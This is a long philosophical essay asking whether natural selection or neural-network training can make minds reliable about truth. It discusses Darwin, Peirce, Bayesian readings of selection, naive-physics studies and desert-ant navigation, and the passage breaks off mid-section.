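# Whether evolution or training can give a mind reliable access to truth

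## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Whether evolved minds can trust their own beliefs is an old problem in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justification. Natural selection shaped the human brain, and a gene that helps its carriers leave more offspring will spread whether or not it also helps them believe what is true. Artificial neural networks now raise the same problem. A network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers set these by gradient-based training, which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters in the direction that lowers a measured error. This report calls selection and training "shaping processes", meaning lawful processes that give a mind its faculties. Both depend on what a system does, and neither includes a step that checks the system's beliefs against the facts. Yet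 people plainly know a good deal about the world, and networks answer many questions correctly. The question is when we should expect a shaping process to produce true beliefs, including true beliefs about the process itself.

### Darwin's doubt

In *To William Graham 3 July 1881*, Charles Darwin responded to *The Creed of Science*, a book by the philosopher and political economist William Graham that he was partway through reading. Darwin rejected the book's claim that laws of nature imply a purpose, but he admitted to an inward conviction that the universe is not the result of chance. He wrote that a "horrid doubt" always arose in him over whether the convictions of a mind that had developed from the minds of lower animals were "of any value or at all trustworthy". He asked whether anyone would trust a monkey's convictions, if a monkey has any. If the doubt is sound, it is what philosophers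 call a defeater, a consideration that removes the justification for a belief. Some defeaters are direct evidence against a belief, but Darwin's would undermine the belief's source.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, reads Darwin as worried about human cognitive faculties in general. Wollen (2021), in *Darwin’s “horrid” doubt, in context*, concludes from the letters and the autobiography that the doubt covered only abstruse metaphysics and theology, along with beliefs that rest on intuition instead of evidence. In 1860 Darwin told the botanist Asa Gray that the question of God was too deep for the human intellect, and that a dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton. In the autobiography he asks whether the human mind can be trusted when it draws "grand conclusions" about a First Cause. In August 1881 he told the civil servant T. H. Farrer that he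 had little faith in the intuitions of a mind which had developed, "as I cannot doubt", from the minds of animals. Darwin treats evolution as settled in that sentence, which he could hardly have done if he doubted all his beliefs.

This is a convincing reading of Darwin, but it doesn't settle how far the doubt should extend, because Darwin's reason for it, our descent from lower animals, applies to every human faculty. Graham, in *From William Graham [before 5 August 1881]*, replied that surely nobody thinks evolution casts suspicion on our powers of reasoning, which developed in the same way and which animals share. He asked why we should then suspect the faculty "which gives data", by which he seems to mean intuition.

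Graham is right that a faculty's animal ancestry doesn't by itself show whether the faculty is reliable. Its reliability on a given subject depends on whether ancestors who got that subject right did better than those who got it wrong. Ancestors who were right about where to find food very probably did better, but it is hard to see how being right about the origin of the universe could have helped them.

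### Reliability, representation and belief

Plantinga calls a faculty reliable, roughly, if "the great bulk of its deliverances are true". The exchange with Graham suggests that this definition should specify a subject, since the same person may judge distances well and first causes badly. It should also specify an environment, since human eyes locate objects well in air but misplace them when the observer looks down into water. Reliability here therefore means a faculty's tendency to produce mostly true beliefs about a given subject in a given environment, so the question of whether "the mind" is reliable in general has no single answer.

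A related notion is truth-tracking. A belief tracks the truth if the believer would have believed something else had the facts been different. A true belief can fail to track the truth, as when someone happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock but would have believed it was that time whenever they looked.

Much confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish useful behaviour, accurate internal representation and true belief. A bird that migrates when the days shorten behaves usefully, because it leaves before the cold arrives. Its brain also has a state that varies with the length of the day and represents it accurately. Neither fact requires the bird to believe that winter is coming. If artificial light kept the days long, the state would still match the light, and the bird might stay into December. The state therefore tracks day length rather than winter, although the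 difference did not matter for most of the species' history.

An encoding is a mapping from states of the world to internal states that keeps some states of the world apart and merges others. The bird's encoding, for example, separates long days from short ones but gives a mild October and a bitter one the same internal state. However well the bird reasons, this encoding alone can't support a belief that depends on telling those two Octobers apart.

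A creature may also represent its surroundings accurately but do nothing useful with the information, and a person may hold a true belief that never affects what they do. So when an animal or a network behaves well, that is some evidence about its representations and weaker evidence about its beliefs.

### Selection and training side by side

| | Natural selection | Gradient-based training |
|---|---|---|
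| What varies | Inherited traits, across the individuals of a population | The parameters of one network, from one step to the next |
| What earns the score | Survival and reproduction of the whole organism | A measured error on examples |
| What persists | Genes of the individuals that reproduce | The adjusted parameters |
| Over what situations | The environments the ancestors lived in | The data or tasks the engineers supply |

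The last row matters for truth. A system's training distribution is the range of situations on which it was scored, with their frequencies, and the term also covers ancestral environments. Its task ecology is the wider mix of tasks and stakes, which includes the fact that a mistake about a cliff edge does more harm than a mistake about a ripe fruit. Generalisation is correct performance on cases that never came up during shaping, and the score alone can't guarantee it. A learner given the numbers 2, 4 and 6 may continue with 8 or with 40, and both continuations fit the data. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit equally well. A family of theorems called no-free-lunch results shows that no bias is best in every possible world.

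Selection and training also differ in ways the table does not show. Genes help build a brain but do not hold a person's beliefs. The brain learns over a lifetime, and most of what it has learned is lost when the brain dies unless other people pick it up. Training changes the parameters that carry what the network has learned, so it resembles evolution in some respects and individual learning in others.

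Evolution and training also differ in how they direct change. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, notes that point mutations, changes at a single place in the genome, are to a first approximation random with respect to their effect on fitness. A training algorithm, by contrast, works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the error. Natural selection does have a direction, however. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, show that it shifts the shares of the types in a population in the direction that raises mean fitness most steeply, given a suitable measure of distance, without anyone computing a derivative. But selection only reweights existing variants, and mutation seldom produces better ones. Many of those better variants are then lost by chance. In a standard model that Otwinowski and LaMont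 cite, a single new genotype with a one per cent advantage has a 99 per cent chance of dying out.

None of this makes training better than evolution at producing true beliefs. Following the computed direction lowers a model's error, but this brings the model closer to truth only to the extent that the measure of error reflects truth. Engineers do choose that measure, though, and can choose one that rewards correct answers on a particular subject, whereas nobody chose fitness as the measure for evolution.

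### When selection resembles inference

There is a mathematical reason to hope that selection might favour truth after all. The simplest description of selection is the replicator rule. Divide a population into types, and let a type's fitness be the average number of offspring its members leave. Then:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

Suppose types A and B each make up 1/2 of the population, with fitnesses 2 and 1. Mean fitness is 3/2, so A's new share is (1/2 × 2) ÷ (3/2) = 2/3, and B's is 1/3.

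Bayes' rule, which governs how to revise the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence, has the same form:

new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ overall probability of the evidence

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis is true. If two hypotheses each start with probability 1/2 and have likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4, the overall probability of the evidence is 0.6, and the new probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. These are the same as before because only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, and it is still two to one.

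Harper (2009) matched the replicator equation to Bayes' rule term by term in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, with population shares corresponding to probabilities, fitness to likelihood, and mean fitness to the overall probability of the evidence. Shalizi (2009) found the same parallel independently in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (Campbell, 2016) describes a much older physical version, a box of falling beads that Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, built to illustrate selection in an 1877 lecture and that statisticians now use to teach Bayes' theorem.

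Campbell goes too far in concluding that natural selection is Bayesian inference. As Iacovacci points out, many systems, such as two savings accounts with different interest rates, grow in proportion to their size and obey the same rule without inferring anything. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) repeats Harper's point that the replicator rule is more general than Bayes' rule, since a type's fitness may depend on what the rest of the population is doing, whereas a likelihood doesn't depend on how probable the rival hypotheses are. The match also holds only for selection without mutation in an infinite population, so it leaves out genetic drift, the random change in shares that affects every real population.

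So when does fitness do the work of a likelihood? Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, give the condition. One must be able to write the fitness of each type, in each state of the environment, as the probability which that type in effect assigns to that state, multiplied by a factor that is the same for all types. Imagine that A and B are annual plants, and that 2 and 1 are their fitnesses in a wet year. In a dry year, let them be 0.5 and 1.5. Divide everything by 2.5, and A has in effect bet 0.8 on wet and 0.2 on dry, while B has bet 0.4 and 0.6. In the long run the average growth rate of each type is

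ln α − H − D

where α is the common factor, H measures how unpredictable the weather is, and D measures the gap between the type's probabilities and the true frequencies. Only D differs from type to type, so the type with the most accurate bet wins. In a climate with four wet years in five, A's bet is exactly right, and B's share relative to A's shrinks by an average of about 28 per cent a year. Where half the years are wet, B's bet lies nearer the truth and B takes over.

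Suppose instead that A resists a blight that strikes in wet and dry years alike, so that its fitness is 2 in both and B's is 1 in both. After one year the shares are again 2/3 and 1/3. But no set of likelihoods matches these fitnesses, because each type's probabilities for wet and dry must add up to 1, and A therefore can't assign a higher probability than B to both. A spreads because it resists blight, so its spread isn't evidence that it predicted the weather correctly. Selection favours the truer hypothesis only where fitness functions as a likelihood, and whether it does has to be determined separately for each faculty and subject.

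Even where the condition holds, there are two reasons for caution. First, the plants have no beliefs; "bet" just describes how their success depends on the weather. Second, a learner may predict well and still be wrong about what produces the data. In Shalizi's example, the sequence 010 can never occur, though every hypothesis under consideration gives it some small probability. As data accumulate, the learner's predictions converge on the true probabilities, but the learner always wrongly treats 010 as possible.

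### What "belief" means for a network

Some readers will object that networks have no beliefs either. This is still disputed, partly over whether belief requires something that a language model, a network trained to predict text, must lack. Another part of the dispute is whether models are coherent enough to have beliefs. They sometimes give contradictory answers when the same question is worded differently, and they give probabilities that they then fail to act on, though people do this too. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its actions well enough.

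Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested that idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each case. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some of the questions and used that number to predict its remaining answers. The predictions for highly capable models ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

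This is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful word for the stronger systems, at least for yes-or-no questions of this sort. It is not evidence that the beliefs are true, since a model could be coherent and wrong throughout. Here, a network believes something if it has an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way, and if we can predict what it will do across differently worded tasks by attributing that belief to it. This definition leaves open whether the network is conscious.

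### Two questions for every case

The cases ahead range from insects to physicists and from small artificial networks to large language models, and two questions apply to each. Does the process that shaped the mind reward truth on this subject, in the environment where the mind now has to work? And how could the mind find out? According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it is in fact reliable, so a reliable mind can have justified beliefs even if it has no way to show that it is reliable. A mind that tries to show this will have to use the faculties it is trying to check.

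## Peirce on why people guess the laws of motion

Four years before Darwin wrote to Graham, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce asked which kinds of reasoning natural selection could explain. Peirce was also a scientist who did research on pendulums, and he wondered how physics ever got started. Infinitely many laws fit any set of observations, yet Galileo, Huygens and Newton found very nearly the right laws of motion within about a century. In a 1910 letter, he called the frequency with which scientists' guesses turn out true "the most surprising of all the wonders of the universe".

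### Where hypotheses come from

Peirce illustrated the difficulty of finding the right pattern in *The Order of Nature*, an 1878 essay collected in *Chance, Love, and Logic*. He took the ages at death of the first five poets in a biographical dictionary: 48, 70, 84, 48 and 45. For each age, the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of one when divided by three. Peirce gave two more such patterns and said there was no end to them. Nobody expects the sixth poet to fit, but the five ages alone give no reason to dismiss the patterns. An investigator who thought every pattern equally promising would never reach the right one.

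Scientists escape this because they guess, and Peirce counted guessing as a kind of inference, which he eventually named abduction. Suppose you find a handful of white beans on a table, search the bags in the room, and find that one holds only white beans. You will guess that the handful came from that bag. Deduction would take you from the contents of the bag to the colour of a handful drawn from it, and induction from the colour of a handful to the contents of its bag. Abduction takes you from a fact to something that would explain it. Peirce's best-known formula for it, from 1903, starts with a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Bellucci and Pietarinen (2020), in *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction*, stress that this conclusion is weak, since it means only that A is worth investigating. Scientists then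 use deduction to work out what else would be true if A were, and induction to check those predictions.

The formula doesn't explain how anyone thinks of A, because A already appears in the second premise. Paavola (2005), in *Peircean abduction*, reports that several critics have made this objection. Peirce's answer, which he developed over about 25 years, was that evolution has given people an initial advantage in guessing.

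### What selection can explain

Peirce's earliest version of the argument, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), is cautious. He says that sound reasoning about practical matters is the most useful quality an animal can have, so natural selection might well have produced it. On other subjects, he thinks an animal probably gains more from "pleasing and encouraging visions", true or not, so selection might produce a tendency to reason badly about them. His evidence is that most people are more hopeful than logic would justify, and that a lifetime of disappointment doesn't usually make them less so.

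Every animal has to deal with moving things, but hardly any needs a science of mechanics. Peirce took up the laws of motion the next year in *The Order of Nature*. A chicken can find its way around as soon as it hatches, although working out the layout of space from the signals of separate nerve endings would be hard even for a great mathematician. Peirce thought the ideas of space, time and force must be innate, meaning that they come to mind with very little prompting, because they appear so early and in such simple animals. He suggested that natural selection had produced them, since no animal could seize its food without something like them.

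Peirce then raised a difficulty for his own suggestion. An animal might have conceptions quite different from the correct ones that still agreed with them in all the ordinary cases it met. For example, an animal might assume that things move only while something pushes them. On rough ground it would be right nearly every time, because a shoved log stops almost at once, but it would be wrong on a frozen lake, where the log keeps sliding.

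Peirce replied that a species is bound to meet novel situations as it develops. An animal whose mechanical ideas still worked in those situations would have an immense advantage, so selection would constantly favour "more and more correct ideas". Once the ideas of force, time, space and mass had become clear enough, finding the exact relations between them would take only a comprehensible degree of genius.

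This is a good argument about generalisation. Unlike a substitute that happens to fit only some cases, a correct idea works in all of them. But selection can act only on situations that ancestors met, and only if getting them wrong reduced survival or reproduction. The animal with the wrong idea about pushing could learn that ice is an exception. It would then do as well on the lake as an animal that understood inertia, so selection would favour neither.

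Peirce did not think selection was enough to explain the "extraordinary accuracy" with which our mechanical conceptions fit nature, and he suspected that there was "some secret here which remains to be discovered". Under Newton's law of gravitation, for example, the force between two bodies falls off with the square of the distance. Peirce says that calling this law simple means only that our minds take it in easily. He asks whether anyone would have discovered it if we had found multiplying one quantity by another no easier than raising a quantity to the power of itself. It is hard to see how an ancestor's survival could have depended on the inverse-square law, so selection can have favoured our knack for such laws only as a by-product of something else.

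### Galileo and the straight line

In *The Architecture of Theories* (1891), Peirce says that a modern physicist who reads Galileo is surprised at how little experiment had to do with the foundations of mechanics. According to Peirce, Galileo appealed mainly to common sense and to *il lume naturale*, the natural light of reason, and always assumed that the true theory would be simple and natural. Peirce wanted to know why this assumption worked. His example is the law of inertia, under which a body with no force acting on it keeps moving at a steady speed in a straight line.

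Peirce denies that any curve is simpler than another in itself, so on his view the straight line's intrinsic simplicity cannot explain why Galileo's followers chose it. A little algebra shows what he means. Replacing every straight line y = ax + b with the parabola y = x² + ax + b adds x² to the height of each point, so two of the parabolas cross at the same value of x as the two lines they replaced. Any two points that are not vertically aligned still lie on exactly one member of the family. Someone who knew only which members of a family met could not tell whether the family was straight or curved.

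In *How to Theorize*, a public lecture, Peirce (1903) argues that straight lines look simple to us because of physics. He starts from a general law of dynamics about how points act on each other along a straight line. From this he infers that a straight line is the shortest path between two points, and that light therefore travels in straight lines. Creatures that see by light can easily pick out such lines, because a straight edge viewed from its end looks like a point, so straightness becomes a prominent idea for them. When one of them asks how a body moves if nothing disturbs it, a straight line is the natural guess. The guess is correct because the same law makes both light and the undisturbed body travel straight.

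The derivation of light's behaviour from mechanics is loose, but the idea behind it fits fairly well with later physics. In general relativity, light and freely falling bodies both follow geodesics, the straightest paths available.

In Peirce's example, the mind acquires a preference for straight lines from light and applies it to moving bodies. Our ancestors rarely, if ever, saw a body move with no force on it, since friction and gravity act on everything around us, but they saw by light every day. The inductive bias they acquired from light happens to generalise to free bodies because one law covers both. If light had bent while free bodies moved in straight lines, a bias acquired in the same way would have led Galileo to the wrong law.

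### Two explanations in one argument

In the 1903 lecture Peirce turned the example into a general argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Certain laws hold throughout the universe.
2. The human mind developed under the influence of those laws.
3. A mind that develops under the influence of a law comes to find the ideas in that law natural.
4. People looking for an explanation try natural ideas first.
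5. So people will guess those laws correctly, or nearly so, far more often than they would by searching blindly.

Peirce thought these considerations "all but demonstrate" that people have a natural light. He added that every animal species has some correct, though very narrow, notions of force and of other minds, and that each species of small bird has its own gift for building nests. He said the history of science completes the proof, because men of genius needed so few guesses to find the laws of nature.

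Peirce's conclusion is more modest than the phrase "natural light" suggests. In another lecture of 1903, which Paavola quotes, he described our insight into nature as "not strong enough to be oftener right than wrong", though strong enough not to be wrong overwhelmingly more often. That would be enough for science as long as the right answer came early among the guesses, since experiment can eliminate the wrong ones. Sometimes it doesn't come very early. Peirce had written in 1877 that Kepler tried 22 irrational hypotheses about the orbit of Mars and reached the right one only when he had run out of others. Twenty-two is very few compared with the infinitely many possible hypotheses, but needing that many tries doesn't seem like good evidence of a natural light.

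The whole argument depends on the third premise, which Peirce supports in two ways that he never clearly separates. The first is his 1878 selection argument, in which animals with better ideas of force leave more descendants. Later evolutionary epistemologists developed arguments of this kind. In the second, Peirce doesn't mention survival. He says that because the reasoning mind is itself a product of the universe, the laws of the universe are "by logical necessity, incorporated in his own being".

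This claim about incorporation can't support the argument, because being part of nature implies only that a system obeys nature's laws, not that it represents them. A stone is a product of the universe too, and every particle of it obeys the laws of mechanics, but it knows no mechanics. A brain obeys those laws just as strictly when it reaches a false conclusion as when it reaches a true one.

In 1891 Peirce wrote that the further physics gets from the phenomena which "directly influenced the growth of the mind", the less we can expect its laws to seem simple. For atoms he thought the presumption in favour of simple laws was "very slender". He doubted that the fundamental laws of mechanics hold for single atoms, and quantum mechanics has since confirmed that doubt. He also thought it quite likely that atoms could move in more than three dimensions. He estimated that if physicists had to try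 theories about atoms at random, there might be trillions to test, and each would take the world's mathematical physicists about half a century. In 1903 he added that the natural light is already dim for the laws of electricity.

Yet our brains consist of atoms and work by electrical signals, so if obeying a law were enough to make it feel natural, atomic physics should come to us as easily as throwing a ball. Our ability to guess laws fades where Peirce says it does only if what matters is which phenomena our ancestors, or we as infants, had to deal with. The straight-line example fits this well, because it includes a creature that uses light to find its way. Peirce would not have minded whether the cause was inheritance or early learning. According to Paavola, he used "instinct" for both inherited dispositions and habits due to "infantile training", since it is hard to tell them apart.

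Einstein's physics is hard for any such account to explain, because it is far from ordinary experience, yet people discovered it. Einstein himself thought it a miracle that we can comprehend the world. De Waal (2016), in *Charles Sanders Peirce and the Abduction of Einstein*, considers the objection that an instinct trained on everyday objects would mislead us in such physics by suggesting that the whole universe resembles our surroundings. He replies that this instinct developed over the entire history of our species and its ancestors, so it is more likely to reflect the inner logic of the world than just its surface.

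It is not clear why a longer history should help, since it only supplies more experience of the same kind. No ancestor ever had to act on the difference between Newton's mechanics and Einstein's. Peirce gave a better answer in his 1903 lecture, where he said that analogy with known laws largely takes over as instinct becomes a weaker guide. Coulomb's law of electric force, for instance, has the same inverse-square form as Newton's law of gravitation. On this account, instinct gives physicists their first few laws, and they reach the more remote ones by analogy with those.

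### Balls in curved tubes

If Peirce is right about the straight line, people should tend to choose it when asked how an undisturbed body moves. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, tested this on 47 students with problems whose correct answer was always a straight line. Fifteen of the students had never studied physics formally, 22 had taken one high school course, and ten had taken at least one college course. They looked at diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and showed how each ball would travel once the force that made it curve was gone.

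*Naive physics*, a report published by the Christian Science Monitor that December, says that 33 per cent of the students drew the ball continuing along a curve after it left a C-shaped tube. For a spiral tube, 51 per cent drew a curve, and for a ball whirled on a string, 30 per cent did. In interviews, some students said that the tube or string would give the ball a curving "momentum" that would gradually wear off. Scholars in medieval Europe similarly thought that a moving body carries an "impetus" and keeps going until the impetus runs out.

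Most of the students chose a straight line for two of the three problems, which gives Peirce's view some support. But 32 of the 47 had taken physics, so it's hard to say how many of the correct answers came from any natural light. The wrong answers also bear on his view, because an impetus that wears off is the kind of substitute conception he described in 1878. It gives roughly the right result for a ball rolling over grass, which slows down and stops, but the wrong result in cases that seldom come up. *Grounding Naïve Physics* (2014) suggests that many mistaken beliefs about motion arise when people apply something they have correctly perceived under some conditions to others.

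Later experiments showed that the answer depends a great deal on how one asks the question. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, showed 80 students a clear plastic tube that lay flat on a board and wound through one and a half turns. Each student drew the path of a ball bearing leaving the tube and the path of water from a hose leaving the same tube. The physics is the same, but 53 students correctly drew a straight path for the water and only 31 did for the ball. Of those who were right about the water, 58 per cent were also right about the ball if they did the water problem first, compared with 37 per cent if they did it second. With so few students, that difference could easily be due to chance.

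In a second experiment with 81 students, Kaiser and her colleagues added a bullet fired from a rifle with a curved barrel, which people felt they knew about from cartoons and films. Fifty-one students were right about both the water and the bullet, and 39 were right about the ball. Solving the two familiar problems first again did not reliably improve answers about the ball. Some students explained the difference by saying that water does not pick up curving momentum as a ball does, or that a bullet goes too fast to pick up the curve. One student who predicted that the ball would keep following the tube's curve had taken two years of high-school physics and got As.

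The researchers concluded that people first search their memory for a similar case, and turn to general ideas about mechanics only if they find none. Those general ideas are often wrong. This is a problem for Peirce, because his natural light was supposed to help with general laws. Many of these students answered correctly for water but couldn't see that the same answer applied to a ball in the same tube.

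In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) showed people correct and incorrect paths for the curved-tube problem, either as moving events or as still pictures. Adults picked the correct path more often when they saw the motion. The visual system seems able to recognise natural motion even in people who would describe or draw it wrongly. We would expect something like this from natural selection, since animals have to judge the motion in front of them but don't have to draw it. This also means that people can't use some of what they know about motion when they theorise, as Galileo would have needed to.

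The general idea also doesn't simply improve with experience. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the curved-tube problem to children aged 4 to 12 and to college students. Preschool and kindergarten children did as well as the students, while school-aged children were more likely to wrongly draw a curved path. On the face of it, several years of watching things move had made the children worse at this problem.

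The natural light may be stronger for principles other than inertia. *Early knowledge of object motion*, a study of infants, cites evidence that adults' basic understanding of objects includes continuity, the principle that an object moves along a path without gaps. Friction constantly hides inertia, but no everyday force makes an object seem to skip part of its path. If our mechanical ideas come from selection or early learning, we should expect a firm grasp of continuity and a shaky one of inertia, which is roughly what these studies suggest.

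### Does the argument go in a circle?

Peirce's belief that evolution has fitted our minds to guess some of nature's laws is itself a guess about nature. The philosopher K. T. Fann objected in 1970 that only abduction could have produced the hypothesis of an affinity between mind and nature, so Peirce can't use that hypothesis to show that abduction is valid.

Bellucci and Pietarinen agree that the argument is circular but deny that the circle is vicious. They point out that for Peirce deduction, induction and abduction are the only kinds of reasoning, and none of them reduces to another. If deduction or induction alone could justify abduction, abduction would not be a separate kind of reasoning. Any justification of abduction therefore has to use abduction. This may explain why the circle is unavoidable, but it gives no reason to trust abduction, since someone who believed in reading tea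 leaves could equally say that the practice can only be justified by reading tea leaves.

Their better reply is that Peirce wanted to test his hypothesis of an affinity between mind and nature against the history of science, by seeing how many guesses survived. This is a real test, because the history could have counted against him, but it isn't a very clean one. Historians remember Kepler's ellipse far better than the thousands of hypotheses that nobody published, which makes scientists look like better guessers than they are. Even a fair count could show only that people guess well, not whether this is due to evolution, education or patient criticism. Peirce saw part of the difficulty. In 1910 he warned that this statistical argument was itself an abduction, so one had to guard against begging the question, and said that it was not his main support.

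Peirce relied at least as much on another argument. In a 1905 letter, he distinguished the cause of abduction's validity, which is that natural influences shaped the mind, from the reason for trusting it, which is "the reason of despair". Only abduction can supply a new idea, so we must either guess or give up hope of learning anything beyond what we perceive. He compared this to whist, where a player is sometimes right to act as if the cards are favorable because the game would be lost otherwise. This is a sound reason to make guesses and test them, but it would be equally sound if we were hopeless at guessing, so it can't be a reason to think our guesses are likely to be true.

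Paavola objects more simply that "instinct" may be only a name for something we do not understand. Saying that scientists succeed because they have a guessing instinct explains nothing unless we also say how the instinct works. Peirce once thought much the same, and in 1883 he rejected the idea that a special adaptation of the mind to the universe was needed to explain why abduction is valid. Paavola proposes to separate the reasoning from the instinct. A detective who lists clues and looks for a story that fits all of them is making an inference that others can check, whereas instinct draws on clues that the guesser has not consciously noticed.

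Peirce told a story about guessing in this second way himself. Someone on a boat had stolen his watch and overcoat, so he had the waiters stand in a row and chatted with each of them, but found no sign of guilt. He told himself that he had to pick someone anyway, at once felt certain which man it was, and turned out to be right. As a partial explanation, he cited experiments he had run with the psychologist Joseph Jastrow in the 1880s, in which people guessed whether the pressure on a fingertip had changed. They were right more often than chance would allow, even when they were not conscious of any change. The participants could not have discovered this by examining their own feelings. Peirce and Jastrow knew it because they had controlled the pressure and could count the correct guesses.

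## The desert ant and the smoke alarm: when selection rewards accuracy

Peirce argued that animals with better ideas of force and space leave more descendants. The many successors to this argument are now called evolutionary epistemology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, the psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term in 1974, though he declined the title of founder. (He is not the Campbell who equated selection with Bayesian inference.) A zoologist had written one of the field's founding texts much earlier.

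### Inborn ideas as organs

Immanuel Kant held that space, time and causality are forms the mind brings to experience. That would explain how we can know in advance that everything we experience will fit them, but it also means that we can't know what things are like in themselves. In 1941 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, in *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology*, agreed that we have these forms before we have any experience. He explained them as the working of the brain, an organ that evolution fitted to the world as it fitted other organs. A horse's hoof suits the ground of the steppe before the horse is born, and a fish's fin suits water before the fish hatches. Lorenz thought it as odd to suppose that the brain determines the laws of nature as to suppose that the fin gives water its properties.

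Lorenz called our inborn forms "inherited working hypotheses", which have to be good enough to live by but need not be exactly true. He compared them to the dots in a newspaper photograph, which looks fine at a glance but not under a magnifying glass. He thought our ideas of space, causality and substance break down similarly in atomic physics. Other animals get by with even coarser pictures. A water shrew learns its paths by rote and follows every bend. It doesn't know when two points far apart along the path are close together in space, whereas a rat soon finds the short cut. The shrew's method still suits it, because it sees poorly and would waste more time feeling its way along the straight line.

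Lorenz also argued that something real lies behind these pictures. He compared species that cope with the same features of the world in very different ways to independent witnesses whose accounts broadly agree. This is a fair point about space, since shrews, rats and people all have to get round the same obstacles. But species that share ancestors and needs may also share mistakes, so they are less independent than good witnesses should be. His argument is weaker when he says that something real must lie behind every detail an animal's senses register, because otherwise they would not have registered it. A signal can have a real cause and still be misleading, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm and there is no fire.

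### The evolution of faculties and the evolution of theories

Any two things are alike in some respects, so what we expect of a new case depends on which likenesses stand out to us. Someone who falls ill after eating a red berry on a Tuesday will be wary of red berries rather than Tuesdays. In *Natural Kinds*, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1969) argued that our sense of likeness serves us so well because of natural selection, since creatures that are always wrong in their inductions tend to die before reproducing.

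Quine did not think this inborn sense of similarity was enough for science. It changes as a person grows up, and theoretical standards eventually replace it. A whale looks like a large fish, but biologists class it with mice. The philosopher John Wilkins posted Quine's passage in *Evolution Quotes* (2012) on his blog Evolving Thoughts, but qualified it. He thinks we inherit only dispositions to form beliefs and measures of similarity, not the beliefs and measures themselves, whereas in science each generation hands actual beliefs to the next.

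Wilkins's point matters because evolutionary epistemology contains two claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* discusses using labels Bradie gave them in 1986. One is that natural selection shaped our cognitive faculties, such as sight and memory. The other is that theories evolve, because scientists propose many and keep the ones that survive testing. Either claim could be true without the other. Bad eyesight may kill an animal, but a scientist can drop a bad theory and survive. Scientists can also test theories on matters that never affected anyone's survival, such as the exact orbit of Mercury.

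In *Evolution and Epistemic Justification*, Vlerick and Broadbent say that selection acted only on the kinds of belief that helped our ancestors to cope. They therefore reject the argument that science tracks the truth because it comes from faculties that selection shaped to track the truth. Any trust in cosmology has to come from how cosmologists test their theories.

Campbell tried to cover both claims with one formula, "blind variation and selective retention". In a passage that Gary Cziko quotes in *Without Miracles*, he calls this process fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". Variation is blind if variants are produced without foreknowledge of which will succeed. Campbell knew that trial and error need not be fatal, and his framework, which the Principia Cybernetica Web summarises, includes "vicarious selectors", processes that stand in for the environment. Someone who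 looks before stepping, for instance, uses sight to reject a step that would lead off a cliff. A stand-in is only as good as its connection with what it replaces, so sight will not prevent a step onto rotten planks that look sound.

Peirce's puzzle is a problem for calling scientists' guesses "blind", since Kepler would hardly have reached the ellipse in 22 tries if he had been drawing from every possible curve. Defenders of Campbell reply that the rules of thumb guiding such guesses came from earlier rounds of blind trial and error. Perhaps they did, but then "blind" describes how the rules arose, not the guesses scientists make with them. Coleman (2002), in *Taking Simmel seriously in evolutionary epistemology*, reports that Campbell wanted to keep objective truth as the goal, so he did not redefine truth as whatever survives.

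### How the ant finds its way home

An animal's sense of where it is makes a good test of Lorenz's claim because experimenters can measure its errors. The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on salt flats in Tunisia. According to Wittlinger's *I glue stilts to ants*, it will travel more than 120 yards from its nest, across terrain without landmarks, to find food. It wanders on the way out but runs almost straight home.

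The ant does this by path integration, which means adding up the direction and length of each stretch it walks. It gets the directions from the position of the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. If it walks distances d₁, d₂ and so on, at angles θ₁, θ₂ and so on from due east, its position relative to the nest is:

distance east = d₁ cos θ₁ + d₂ cos θ₂ + …

distance north = d₁ sin θ₁ + d₂ sin θ₂ + …

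Suppose a desert ant walks 60 metres east, 90 north, 20 west and 60 south. It has walked 230 metres and is now 40 metres east and 30 metres north of the nest, so home is √(40² + 30²) = 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. The ant doesn't have to remember the route if it keeps running totals of how far east and north it has gone. Its nervous system has to reach roughly the same answer, though presumably without trigonometry.

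Biologists did not know how the ant measures distance. It judges distance well in complete darkness and regardless of the load it carries, so it can't be relying mainly on the ground moving past its eyes or on the energy it uses. In 2006, Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf published the first test of a 1904 proposal that the ant keeps some tally of its steps.

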